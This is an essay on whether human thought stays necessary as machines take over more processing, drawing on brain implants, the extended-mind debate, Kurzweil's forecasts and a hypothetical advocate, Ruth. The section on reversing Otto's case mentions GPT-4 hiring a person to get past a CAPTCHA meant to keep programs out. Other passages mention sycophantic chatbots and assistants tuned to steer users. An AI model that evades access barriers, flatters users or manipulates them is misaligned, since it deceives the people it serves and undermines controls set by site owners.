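# Whether human thought stays necessary in systems that combine human and machine processing

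## What it means for the human part to become dispensable

Human-machine integration joins human brains and machines in lasting systems that produce thoughts, decisions or work together. The human part of such a system is the biological brain's share, and the machine part is everything artificial. An accountant using a spreadsheet is a simple example. Some engineers and philosophers expect much closer integration, in which electronics sit inside the brain or replace its tissue. The long-run questions are whether the human part will stop adding anything, whether the person would survive its loss, and whether the machine part could carry on if there were no people at all.

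Casey Harrell, an environmental advocate with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), communicates through a brain implant, one of the closer combinations of human and machine processing. ALS degrades the connections between brain and muscle. Harrell was diagnosed in 2020, and he lost the ability to walk, then to use a mouse and keyboard, then to speak intelligibly, according to *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, an account he wrote with Nicholas Card, a researcher at the University of California, Davis. In 2023 the neurosurgeon David Brandman placed four arrays of microelectrodes in a region of Harrell's brain that coordinates speech. Their 256 electrodes record activity while he tries to talk, and software turns the recording into text. Another decoder moves a cursor. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with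 ALS* (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers on hand, at an average of 56 words a minute. He has returned to full-time work, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

Harrell decides what to say, and his machines turn his attempts to speak into text. If he stopped trying to speak, they would stop producing text.

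Ruth is an imaginary advocate whose machines take over more than the channel. At first she writes everything, and software finds the statutes for her. A few years later the software drafts the letters and she corrects them. Later it also picks the targets of each campaign, and she rarely corrects its work. Then she falls ill, and surgeons give her an implant like Harrell's. Dictating whole letters tires her, so she comes to use the implant only to approve or refuse finished drafts. A newer program predicts her decisions so accurately that the office stops waiting for her to make them. Finally the disease reaches the rest of her brain, and surgeons replace the failing tissue, piece by piece, with functional duplicates, which are artificial parts with exactly the same input-output behaviour as the originals, until no biological brain remains. No surgeon can do this today, but philosophers have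 discussed the procedure at length.

The office manager might say Ruth stopped being needed on the day her corrections no longer improved the letters, or on the day nobody waited for her verdict. Her husband would probably say that neither day had anything to do with whether she was needed. They agree on the facts but are thinking of different things she might be needed for.

### Four standards of loss

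The human part of a system is dispensable if one could remove it without loss, and what counts as loss depends on the standard. Four standards matter here, and people easily switch between them because they use the word "dispensable" for all four.

One test of dispensability is whether the system performs its task worse without the human part. Ruth's office could compare letters sent with her corrections against letters sent without them, using a stated measure such as the share that get a reply from an official. The difference is her marginal contribution, which can be negative. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on human-AI collaboration, reports that mixed teams tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgement and decision tasks, though they gain at creating content. The result depends on the measure, since Ruth may add nothing to the reply rate and still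 catch the one letter in a thousand that would have ruined the organisation.

Economic output is a different standard. It concerns what a firm or a whole economy produces, not how well someone does a given task. Suppose Ruth's corrections make every letter slightly better but delay each one by a day. The office may produce more of value without her, even though the letters would be worse. Or suppose her corrections are worthless, but legislators will only meet a human being. The campaigns would then fail without her.

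The husband wants to know whether the person survives the loss of the biological brain. The office's records don't help answer this. When the office stopped waiting for Ruth's verdicts, she no longer contributed to its work, but she was no less alive. During the final operation, the functional duplicates are stipulated to do whatever the tissue would have done, so performance stays level, but whether Ruth is still there remains entirely open. Anyone who infers from her unchanged behaviour that she has survived is also assuming something about what survival consists in.

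The last standard, continuation, is whether the system would keep running if there were no people at all. An office that has managed without Ruth for years still depends on the people who run power stations, make chips and repair the building. Each of them may be replaceable by somebody else, but that doesn't mean the system could lose all of them at once. Arguments that begin with particular workers losing their jobs and end with a machine civilisation that needs nobody have to explain how a system that can replace any one person could run without people.

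Harrell's case gives another combination of answers. His brain is indispensable to performance, because the decoders have nothing to decode without it. His survival does not depend on the implant in the same way, because he was alive before he had it, though far less able to talk to anyone.

All four are complicated by the fact that the human part is defined biologically and may not be the same as the person. Defenders of cognitive extension, the thesis that things outside the brain can be literal parts of a person's mind, could argue that some of Ruth's software had become part of her. On that view, her brain's share of the processing might shrink without her own share shrinking.

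### From tool to upload

The arrangements that people have built or proposed differ in how closely they join brain and machine. In the loosest, the machine is a tool. Tong traces this idea to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 report on augmenting the human intellect treated a person, a language, a set of artifacts, a method of working and the training to use them as a single system under the person's control. In a team, the machine is more like a colleague. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. Designers still argue over which model to follow. The choice affects whether the human is dispensable, because a team may well carry on after losing a member, while a tool does nothing without a user.

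An implant lets a machine exchange signals directly with neurons, but the machine's role can be large or small however closely it is connected to the brain. Harrell has electrodes in his cortex and composes every sentence himself. Software on a distant server was already writing Ruth's letters when she had no implant.

Gradual replacement goes further than implants, exchanging brain tissue for artificial parts while the person goes on living. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes one hypothetical method, in which a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and takes its place once the simulation is good enough. The device then moves to the next neuron and repeats the process until none of the originals remain. The replacement circuits might sit in the skull, or the processing might run on a computer elsewhere,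 linked to the remaining brain by radio.

An upload is a mind run on a computer from a detailed copy of a particular brain. In the version that Chalmers says many people expect first, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a simulation. This destroys the original brain. A scan that left it intact would need imaging fine enough to capture the dynamics of individual synapses, and he saw no such technology coming soon. He also counts gradual replacement as uploading, but it leaves no moment when the old brain has stopped and the new system has yet to start, a difference that will matter for survival.

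The human part of a combined system can shrink through augmentation or replacement. Augmentation adds machine processing to a working brain, which changes what the whole system can do. The brain stays the same, but its share of the total falls. This is the process behind the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a mostly nonbiological intelligence. In replacement, functional duplicates take over from parts of the brain, so the brain itself shrinks, eventually to nothing, while the system's abilities stay the same.

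So a claim that the human part will shrink to insignificance needs to specify whether the process is augmentation or replacement. In augmentation, the brain is still there and one can test what it adds, but in replacement a performance test is uninformative because the parts were chosen to pass it. Chalmers deliberately combines the two. He thinks that if people are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, they will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", moving to a computer first and enhancing the result afterwards. This claim leaves open whether people should want to keep up or will manage to.

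### Two proposals from 1960

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to end even as he proposed it. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He distinguished the symbiosis he hoped for from two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", there is only one organism, and the equipment helps it. In what he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", engineers have tried to automate everything and fallen short. The operators who remain do whatever could not feasibly be automated, and he wrote that they are there "more to help than to be helped".

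His case for symbiosis rested partly on a study of his own work. In 1957 he tried to keep track of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He conceded that one moderately technical person was an inadequate sample. Still, the result suggested a division of labour in which computers would do the preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with situations too improbable for anyone to have programmed. He qualified the part about goals, saying that people would supply them "at least in the early years".

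He did not expect this division to last. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then thought exclusive to it, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. He based its length on the estimate of a study group on Air Force research that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". Counted from 1965, that range would put the end of the period of use between 1975 and 2465.

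A range that wide is hardly a forecast, and Licklider made the concession about the distant future mainly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. His thin evidence for it consisted of a program that proved plane geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and several others that rivalled people in restricted areas. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) takes from the paper the idea that augmentation may be a transient stage on the way to full automation, yet long enough to be worth planning for. That seems a fair reading, but the claim is only about performance. Licklider does not argue that people could survive the loss of their brains, or that computers could keep themselves going after the partnership ended.

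The word "cyborg" comes from a proposal published the same year, with nearly the opposite division of labour. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline (1960) proposed adapting astronauts to space instead of sending an earthly environment with them. They compared the latter to a fish taking a little water with it onto land. Their cyborg was an organism with built-in devices that extend its automatic self-regulation and, like the body's own controls, work without conscious attention. One device would sense blood pressure, compare it with a reference value and release a drug from an implanted pump according to the difference. A fuel cell run in reverse would do the work of the lungs.

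Clynes and Kline wanted the machine part to take over the chores of staying alive, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". They thought an astronaut who had to keep checking the equipment merely to survive would be its slave. Yet for flights of a year or more they also suggested cooling the astronaut's body to save food and oxygen, since the astronaut would have little reason to be awake for long except in an emergency. In that design the human part contributes almost nothing to running the ship for most of the voyage, but nobody would call it dispensable, because the voyage is for the astronaut's sake.

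### Same kind of mind, same individual

Whether a machine could take over from a brain without loss to the person depends on two philosophical ideas that are easy to confuse. The first concerns what makes something a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays that role. On this view, if a silicon circuit played it in another creature, that creature would be in pain too. Biological theorists of consciousness reject this, at least for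 conscious experience, which they consider essentially biological.

Functionalism is a claim about kinds of state, whereas survival concerns an individual. Two poodles can closely resemble each other, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are not numerically identical, because a thing has that relation only to itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains. A single thing can also change its qualities and remain the same thing, as a hot poker does when it cools overnight. When people say that someone is "not the same person" after a bereavement or a head injury, they mean that she has changed, which she could do only if she still existed. The question about Ruth's survival is whether she still exists, even if she has changed.

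Chalmers separates the two ideas by imagining a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. He accepts that the twin would have the same kinds of conscious state as he does. But if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would be dead. So even if functionalism is true, and the system at the end of Ruth's operation thinks and feels just as she did, that doesn't settle whether the system is Ruth. Her case differs from the twin's because a series of small steps connects her to the later system, and each step leaves nearly everything in place. Philosophers who think survival depends on psychological continuity will give this difference more weight than those who think it depends on the life of an organism.

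## When a machine counts as part of a mind

In the paper "The Extended Mind" (1998), Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark gave the standard argument for cognitive extension, a view that would allow some of Ruth's software to be part of her mind. They argued that a process of thinking can run partly outside the head and, more strongly, that some of a person's beliefs can be stored there.

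### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers illustrated the claim about processes with the computer game Tetris, whose players judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. A player can rotate the shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They thought the implant's rotation would be as much a part of the player's thinking as rotation in imagination. But the implant and the button may perform the same computation, and the obvious difference between them is that the button's circuitry lies outside the skull. Under their parity principle, this difference should not count, and a process in the world is part of the cognitive process if people would readily call it cognitive were it going on in the head. In a remark quoted in *Extended active inference*, Clark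 described the principle as a way of getting free of prejudice in favour of biology.

The claim about beliefs rests on an example with two imaginary New Yorkers. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He also hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

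The argument starts with Inga, who believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, just as people still believe that Paris is in France while they sleep. This stored information counts as a belief because, combined with her wish to see the exhibition, it leads her to 53rd Street. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, and by the parity principle, the fact that it is outside his skin is no reason to treat it differently. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

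Someone who rejects functionalism can deny that playing the same role as a mental process makes something part of a mind, and even a functionalist has to decide how closely the two roles must match. The parity principle requires treating the same process alike inside and outside the head, but it doesn't settle whether that process counts as thinking. If looking up an entry in a list on paper is not thinking, perhaps the same lookup inside the head would not be thinking either.

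Clark and Chalmers did not want every source of information to qualify. As Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, recounts, Clark saw no value in a theory on which he knew everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had paid for a set and kept it in his garage. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

- Constant availability: he always has it, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
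- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty when he needs it.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there about as readily as other people accept what they remember.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the past endorsement criterion, because people can presumably acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted. The later list that Smart takes from Clark has only the other three criteria.

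### Objections from coupling and embedding

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this reasoning infers that something is part of a mind merely because it is coupled to one. Ruth's computer depends constantly on the power grid, and a power surge affects what the computer does, yet nobody calls the grid part of the computer. The philosopher Susan Schneider reports their more specific objection in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). Information from a notebook reaches the brain through the senses, as information from a street sign does, and critics deny that the brain integrates it the way it integrates information from its own regions. They add that a healthy person who forgets her laptop can still function, which suggests that the laptop was never part of her cognitive system.

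Clark replies that a single neuron cannot think any more than a notebook can, and that it belongs to a thinking system only because of its connections to the rest. This shows that a part of a mind need not be able to think by itself, but it doesn't show that Otto's connection to his notebook is of the right kind.

Adams and Aizawa also hold that marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark responds by imagining a Martian whose biological memory stores pictures of pages and recalls them on demand. The stored words would have only conventional meaning, but Clark expects people would still call the process Martian thinking.

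Implants are a better test of the complaint about integration. In a 2009 letter, Clark described Diva, a woman who loses the ability to divide numbers through brain damage and regains it when surgeons add a silicon chip to her brain. Schneider accepts that Diva's thinking runs partly on the chip, and adds that the same device could do this from outside the body over a fast enough wireless link. Her doubts about laptops therefore concern how richly a device exchanges information with the brain, which is a matter of degree. A close connection is not enough to make a device part of a mind, however. The decoders that turn Casey Harrell's attempted speech into text read directly from his cortex, but they function more like a vocal tract than a memory.

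The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts most of the facts about tools but rejects Clark and Chalmers's description of them. He holds that cognition is embedded, meaning that it takes place in an organism that relies heavily on its surroundings. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, both camps study tool use, but only the extended-mind camp considers some tools literal parts of the mind. Rupert argues that the embedded view explains the same behaviour with a less radical claim. He also argues that notebook entries differ so much from biological memories in their details that a science of memory gains nothing by grouping them together.

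Clark answers that he needs only a similarity of "coarse functional role", enough to make sense of what Otto does. Otto went to 53rd Street because he wanted to see the exhibition and believed that the museum was there. One could say instead that he believed the address was in his notebook and then looked it up, but this adds a step that nobody adds when explaining Inga's actions. Clark seems to have the stronger argument for everyday explanation, and Rupert for the laboratory study of memory. The choice matters less than the literature might suggest. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that people's agency depends on their tools whether the tools are part of their thinking or only influence it.

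### Applying the conditions to language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it, and people now consult such models about much more than addresses. The conditions of availability and access seem easy to meet, since people can use the models on their phones. But Smart pointed out, when considering the web, that people have their phones with them all the time yet can't reach the information without a signal, because it is stored elsewhere. He concluded that access to the information is what matters and that a separate condition about availability adds little. Online models meet the access condition until the connection fails or the provider withdraws the service.

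A more serious difference is that Otto's entry was in the notebook before he looked. A model composes its answer when someone asks, and may compose a different one tomorrow, so it is hard to say what Ruth is supposed to have believed before she typed her question. Smart argues that a person who looks something up online forms an ordinary belief inside her head at that moment. Human recall is partly reconstruction too, so the contrast is not absolute, but Inga's memory reliably reconstructs the same street.

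Newly generated text cannot meet the condition of past endorsement, because nobody can have accepted a sentence before it existed. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for such cases, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and the extended processes that Clark and Chalmers described. If Ruth begins a letter and accepts the software's suggestion for the rest of the paragraph, she has come up with part of the resulting thought herself and adopted the rest.

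Trust is harder to assess, because the condition concerns whether the user trusts the machine, not whether she should. Schneider, writing in early 2025, lists the weaknesses of chatbots as fabricated answers, bias, opaque workings, and sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's opinions. Later models may well do better. But a user who checks each answer fails the trust condition, because she is treating the model like another person's opinion. The credulous user who checks nothing therefore has the stronger claim to an extended mind. This may be only an oddity of the condition, since people also trust their own faulty memories, but it means that extending a person's mind in this sense can leave her worse informed. Smart makes a similar point about knowledge. On one influential account, a person knows something only if her own abilities help explain why she is right, and most readers of Wikipedia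 had no part in making it accurate.

The closest present-day counterpart to Otto may be the taxi driver whom Telakivi and colleagues describe. She always has an AI navigation app running and follows it without question as long as things seem to go well. Without it she could hardly find her way around the city. Her trust is reasonable partly because she usually finds out about a wrong turn within minutes, whereas Ruth may never find out that a letter got a statute wrong.

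A personalised assistant that stored what Ruth had told it and what she had approved would be more like Otto's notebook, and would come closer to meeting the criterion of past endorsement. However, Schneider warns that a chatbot with detailed information about a user can exploit her weaknesses, and that its owner can mine the conversations for data. Sycophancy also makes an assistant less like the notebook. Otto's notebook lists 53rd Street whatever he would like to be true, whereas a sycophantic model restates the user's own view in better prose, and she accepts it readily because she already held it.

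Ruth also can't inspect how such an assistant arrives at its suggestions, or see who has adjusted it. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish between whether a tool is part of someone's cognitive processes and whether it is part of her as an agent. The second depends on whether she is in control or somebody is manipulating her. An assistant tuned to steer Ruth towards a sponsor's campaigns could be part of her cognitive processes without being part of the agent who is responsible for the letters.

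AI agents, which are language models that use other software and act over many steps, fit the comparison even less well. Telakivi and colleagues adopt a distinction between a person extended by a device and a collective of a person and a machine. In the extended case, the device has no autonomy, and only the person and device together act. A program that picks campaign targets for a week without asking anyone looks more like a colleague than a notebook. The more a machine does on its own initiative, the weaker the case for crediting its work to the user's mind, so extension offers limited reassurance to anyone worried about a shrinking human share. Ruth's software gained initiative as her own part declined.

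### The organism at the centre

In "Supersizing the Mind" (2008), Clark holds that human thinking sometimes extends into tools and other parts of the environment, but that even then the organism, and within it the brain, "remains the core and currently the most active element". He calls cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". The word "currently" makes part of this a claim about the state of technology, since a brain could stop being the most active element if its devices did more of the processing. Being the core seems to be a different property, which Clark doesn't explain in the quoted sentence.

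In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested whether a language model with an external memory, like Otto's, counts as extended. They built "Digital Andy" by connecting a 2023 OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database, adds the most relevant passages to the question, and sends both to the model.

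One doubt was that the model might not need the database. With the database switched off, it answered "Who is Otto?" by describing the name's Germanic origins. When told to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto as the man with the notebook, still without the database, so its training data presumably included Clark's work. Smart and colleagues concluded that this overlap is harmless. If Inga looks up the address in a notebook although she could have remembered it, the notebook still guides her exactly as Otto's guides him. Her memory would matter only if she read the entry and ignored it.

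The other doubt was harder to resolve. Otto opens his notebook himself, but the app, not the model, starts the search and receives the answer. The model could just as well be called part of the app's extended system as the app part of the model's. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy probably does not count as extended, though they say that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much the point matters. The objection would not apply to models that start their own searches, which already exist.

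On this account, the centre of an extended system is whatever starts the loop and acts on the result. Reversing Otto's case raises the question of whether his brain could become the extension. In the reversed case, a device replaces the notebook and does nearly all of his thinking. It chooses the exhibition, plans the route and works out what he will say to the friend he meets there, while his brain handles little more than walking, seeing and recognising faces.

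Otto's own thought is still necessary if he wakes up wanting to look at paintings and asks the device what is on. The device serves as a much larger version of his notebook. It may do 99 per cent of the processing, but the sequence begins with his wish and ends with his walk to the museum.

Suppose instead that the device manages Otto's day. When its camera fails to identify someone, it asks Otto for a name and uses his answer to plan. It can reach him whenever he is awake, and it accepts what he says without checking. His brain then meets roughly the conditions that the notebook used to meet. Smart calls such an arrangement "human-extended machine cognition" and describes phones and similar devices as two-way plugs through which people and online systems can draw on each other. A single request would not be enough. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 once hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle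 meant to keep programs out of websites. GPT-4 started that loop and used the result, but the worker was no more part of its mind than a passer-by who gives Otto directions is part of his.

The reversal also requires the device to have a mind to extend, which most philosophers would dispute. Smart expects this to be the main point of contention. For readers who won't call a language model a thinker, Smart and colleagues suggest speaking of extended computation instead of extended cognition, and that term works here too. Otto's brain would then be a component in the device's computation, and whether it was a component in anyone else's thinking would stay open. So the brain becomes the extension only if the device both controls the loop and is a thinker.

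Even then, Otto would still have his own mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. Nobody would conclude that the partner who does the remembering was a mere accessory. A brain can be the centre of one mind and part of another, though someone prompted for names all day may have little time for their own thinking.

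### People as nodes of a larger network

Schneider's Global Brain Argument moves the centre further away, from a device to a network. She argues that AI will keep improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These are either superintelligences, which outdo humans at everything, or "savants", which are far better than humans at some things and markedly deficient at others. At least one of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet. It is also a complex adaptive system, meaning that its behaviour arises from the interactions of many parts that adjust to one another, as in an economy. People connect to it as "d-nodes", exchanging information in both directions. If all this holds, the connected people are part of a global brain.

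Schneider thinks chatbots already qualify as savants and social media users are already d-nodes, since the platforms take in users' data and send back material chosen to hold their attention. She is less sure that any existing system is a global brain, because companies and governments may run networks that outsiders cannot examine. In January 2025 she expected a global brain to exist within five to ten years if one did not already.

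Adams and Aizawa object to inferring that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because it is connected to it. In Schneider's global brain, the step from connection to being a part follows almost by definition, because a node is anything that supplies sensory input or computes a function for the system. Even a humidity sensor counts as a one-way node. A person with a phone easily qualifies, but calling her part of a global brain is then a much weaker claim than calling Otto's notebook part of a mind. Schneider says explicitly that being a d-node does not by itself make a person's cognition extended. She thinks people with well-integrated implants would meet the standard for extended cognition, but laptop users probably would not.

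The network may have no centre. If an organisation controls it, which Schneider calls the "leashed in" version, the centre lies outside the user, in a company or state that still consists largely of people. In the autonomous version, the network develops goals that none of its owners chose, through interactions across all its parts. Some parts may serve as hubs without any of them being the centre, as Otto is in the system he forms with his notebook. This does not refute Clark's claim, which is about human thinking. Each user's thinking could remain centred on her own body while she supplied data to a network that had no centre.

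Schneider compares a person in such a network to an ant that has no conception of how its colony works. A colony can lose one ant without noticeable harm but cannot lose them all, and she does not show whether the network depends on people in the same way. Her definition includes human users as one example of a node, alongside data centres and cameras, but does not require any.

Whether something is part of a mind is a separate question from whether it is needed. When Inga consults a notebook for an address she also remembers, the notebook is part of her thinking, but she could reach the museum without it. The power grid is not part of anyone's mind, but Ruth's software stops without it. A philosopher might persuade the office manager that the software had become part of Ruth's mind, or even that Ruth had become part of the software's. The manager would not learn from either conclusion what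 Ruth's brain was adding to the letters.

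## The argument from the machine's growing share

One argument that people will become dispensable doesn't depend on testing what anyone's brain adds to the work. It compares how much processing the two parts of a system do:

1. The capacity of a biological brain is fixed.
2. The capacity of the machine part grows exponentially.
3. So the brain's share of the total processing tends to zero.
4. A part's importance to a system follows its share of the processing.
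5. So the human part becomes negligible.

Kurzweil has argued for more than twenty years that the biological share of thought will shrink. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he put the human brain at 10^16 calculations a second and expected the figure to be the same fifty years later. He estimated that machines in 2002 were about a million times weaker and would catch up in the 2020s. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he applied the comparison to a single brain. Once a brain contains machine intelligence, he argued, that intelligence will at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same, so the nonbiological part "will ultimately predominate". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s. By then the nonbiological parts of their minds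 would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds many millions of times over.

Suppose an add-on starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. After *t* years it has 2^*t*/1000 times the brain's capacity, and the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + 2^*t*/1000). This share falls slowly at first, and after five years the brain still does 97 per cent of the processing. The add-on matches the brain's capacity after ten years. After twenty it has about a thousand times the brain's capacity, and after thirty about a million times.

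### Still human, or a lost child

Kurzweil welcomes this outcome. He writes in *The Six Epochs* that future machines will be human "even if they are not biological", because he thinks the habit of going beyond their limits is what makes people human. He doesn't expect unenhanced people to disappear. Machines would look after them, using only a trivial part of the machines' intelligence.

Hugo de Garis, who led research projects to build artificial brains, makes even larger forecasts and reaches a much darker conclusion. He calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he claims that a grain of sugar has trillions of times more potential computing capacity than a human brain. He imagines a mother who has such a grain added to her newborn baby's brain. Only about a trillionth of the child's mental capacity would then go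 to human thoughts, and de Garis concludes that the mother has in effect "killed" her baby.

He offers the story to explain the revulsion of the "Terrans", his name for people who oppose building artilects. In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he writes that Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect. He publicly sides with the Terrans because he wants humanity to have the chance to stop work like his, but he says he is at heart a "Cosmist", someone who wants artilects built even at the risk of human extinction.

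Kurzweil and the Terrans could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the machine part belongs to the person. The brain's share can't settle that. The Terrans' verdict on the baby also doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because a trillionth of the enlarged capacity is still a whole human brain, and nobody has removed any of it. The mother would have lost her child if the added processing took control of the child's behaviour or drowned out its thoughts. That might well happen, but it would depend on how the two parts were connected, and it could happen with a much smaller add-on.

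### How the growth forecasts have fared

The claims that the brain's capacity is fixed and that the machine's capacity grows exponentially are empirical. If both are true, it follows arithmetically that the brain's share of the total falls.

The first claim is true of brains as they are, because a skull has room for only so many connections. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, considers adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, which could in theory increase biological capacity without limit. He assumes that the risk to the user's identity rises with the size of the graft. The proposal is theoretical, and the added neurons would presumably be as slow as the existing ones.

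The second claim has broadly held up, but growth has been slower than Kurzweil predicted. In his 2005 book, he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year and that the rate of growth was rising. By his count in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given about 262,000 times as much. The actual increase equals one doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. The two books don't use quite the same measure, but his figures show steady exponential growth with no sign of acceleration.

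In *Questions and Answers*, written to accompany the 2005 book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020. The 2024 book charts the best price-performance up to 2023 on a scale that ends at a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 10^15 for $1,000, so computers had not reached the forecast level three years after his date. He also expected effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, but neuroscientists do not have them. His forecast that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 has held up better, and he told Science Friday that most people now expected it sooner.

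A reviewer for Nautilus complains that Kurzweil treats technological progress as a straight line, although its history is full of dead ends. Kurzweil answers in *Questions and Answers* that overall progress is predictable even though single projects are not, just as the behavior of a gas is predictable even though the path of one molecule is not. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they turned to transistors. The record since 2005 gives him some support. Slower growth would also only postpone the result. With a doubling every sixteen months, the add-on in the example would take forty years instead of thirty to reach a million times the brain's capacity.

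A more serious gap in the argument is that computing can get cheaper without more of it being joined to a brain. Harrell's implant adds nothing to his memory or reasoning. Most of the growth has been in phones and data centres, which people use through their eyes and fingers. If those count as the machine part, the argument doesn't need implants. But if the argument is about a merger inside the skull, the price of chips doesn't show how fast the machine part will grow.

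### Why share does not measure need

Even if the machine's share keeps growing, no measurement of that growth could show that a larger share means greater importance. The brain is a counterexample. The brainstem is only a few centimetres long and contains a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, but people can't breathe unaided without it. The cerebellum has more than half of the neurons, as Kurzweil himself mentions, yet doctors have described people born without one who learned to walk and speak, although late and with difficulty. A ship's helmsman, similarly, steers it while supplying almost none of its power.

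A part's importance follows its share when contributions add up. If two pumps fill a tank and one supplies a millionth of the flow, removing that pump makes almost no difference. If *H* is the human contribution and *M* the machine's, the output in this case is *H* + *M*. But the output might be closer to *H* × *M*, as when a driver and an engine move a lorry. Removing the driver then reduces the output to zero, however powerful the engine is. Most real work is probably somewhere in between, and one can't tell where from the growth of *M*.

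A person's share of the processing can also change without affecting the work or her role in it. If Ruth's office bought a second server and ran calculations on it that nobody used, her brain's share would fall, but her letters and her effect on them would stay the same.

A veto is another tiny contribution that can matter a great deal. While Ruth's office waited for her yes or no, her answer decided whether each letter went out. Once the office stopped waiting, her contribution was the same size but no longer decided anything. The comparison with the brainstem therefore doesn't show that the human part is necessary, since the appendix is also small and surgeons remove it. A small human share might be decisive if, say, only people can supply a system's goals, but that would have to be shown separately.

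### The human part as a brake

A better argument for dispensability concerns speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a human being's overall throughput is about 10 bits per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her output is about 10 bits per second. Other activities, including speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube, have similar rates. The measure ignores anything that doesn't affect the result. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, pressing a key a little harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

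The senses take in about a billion bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* goes through the calculation: each of the six million cones in one eye passes on about 270 bits per second, for a total of some 1.6 billion. So the typist's choices amount to about a hundred-millionth of what reaches her senses. That small share doesn't make her choice of words negligible, which is one more reason to distrust arguments from share. The figure does suggest that people can make only a few decisions in the time that a computer makes billions of calculations.

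The exact speed of human thought is in dispute. The implant maker Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in fast connections, objects in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* that Zheng and Meister assume 10 bits per second captures everything that matters. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also from Paradromics, puts the bottleneck at under 50 bits per second. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, though nobody has measured one. If Angle's ceiling is right, people are less than five times as fast as Zheng and Meister estimate, which would hardly change a comparison with machines that are a million times faster.

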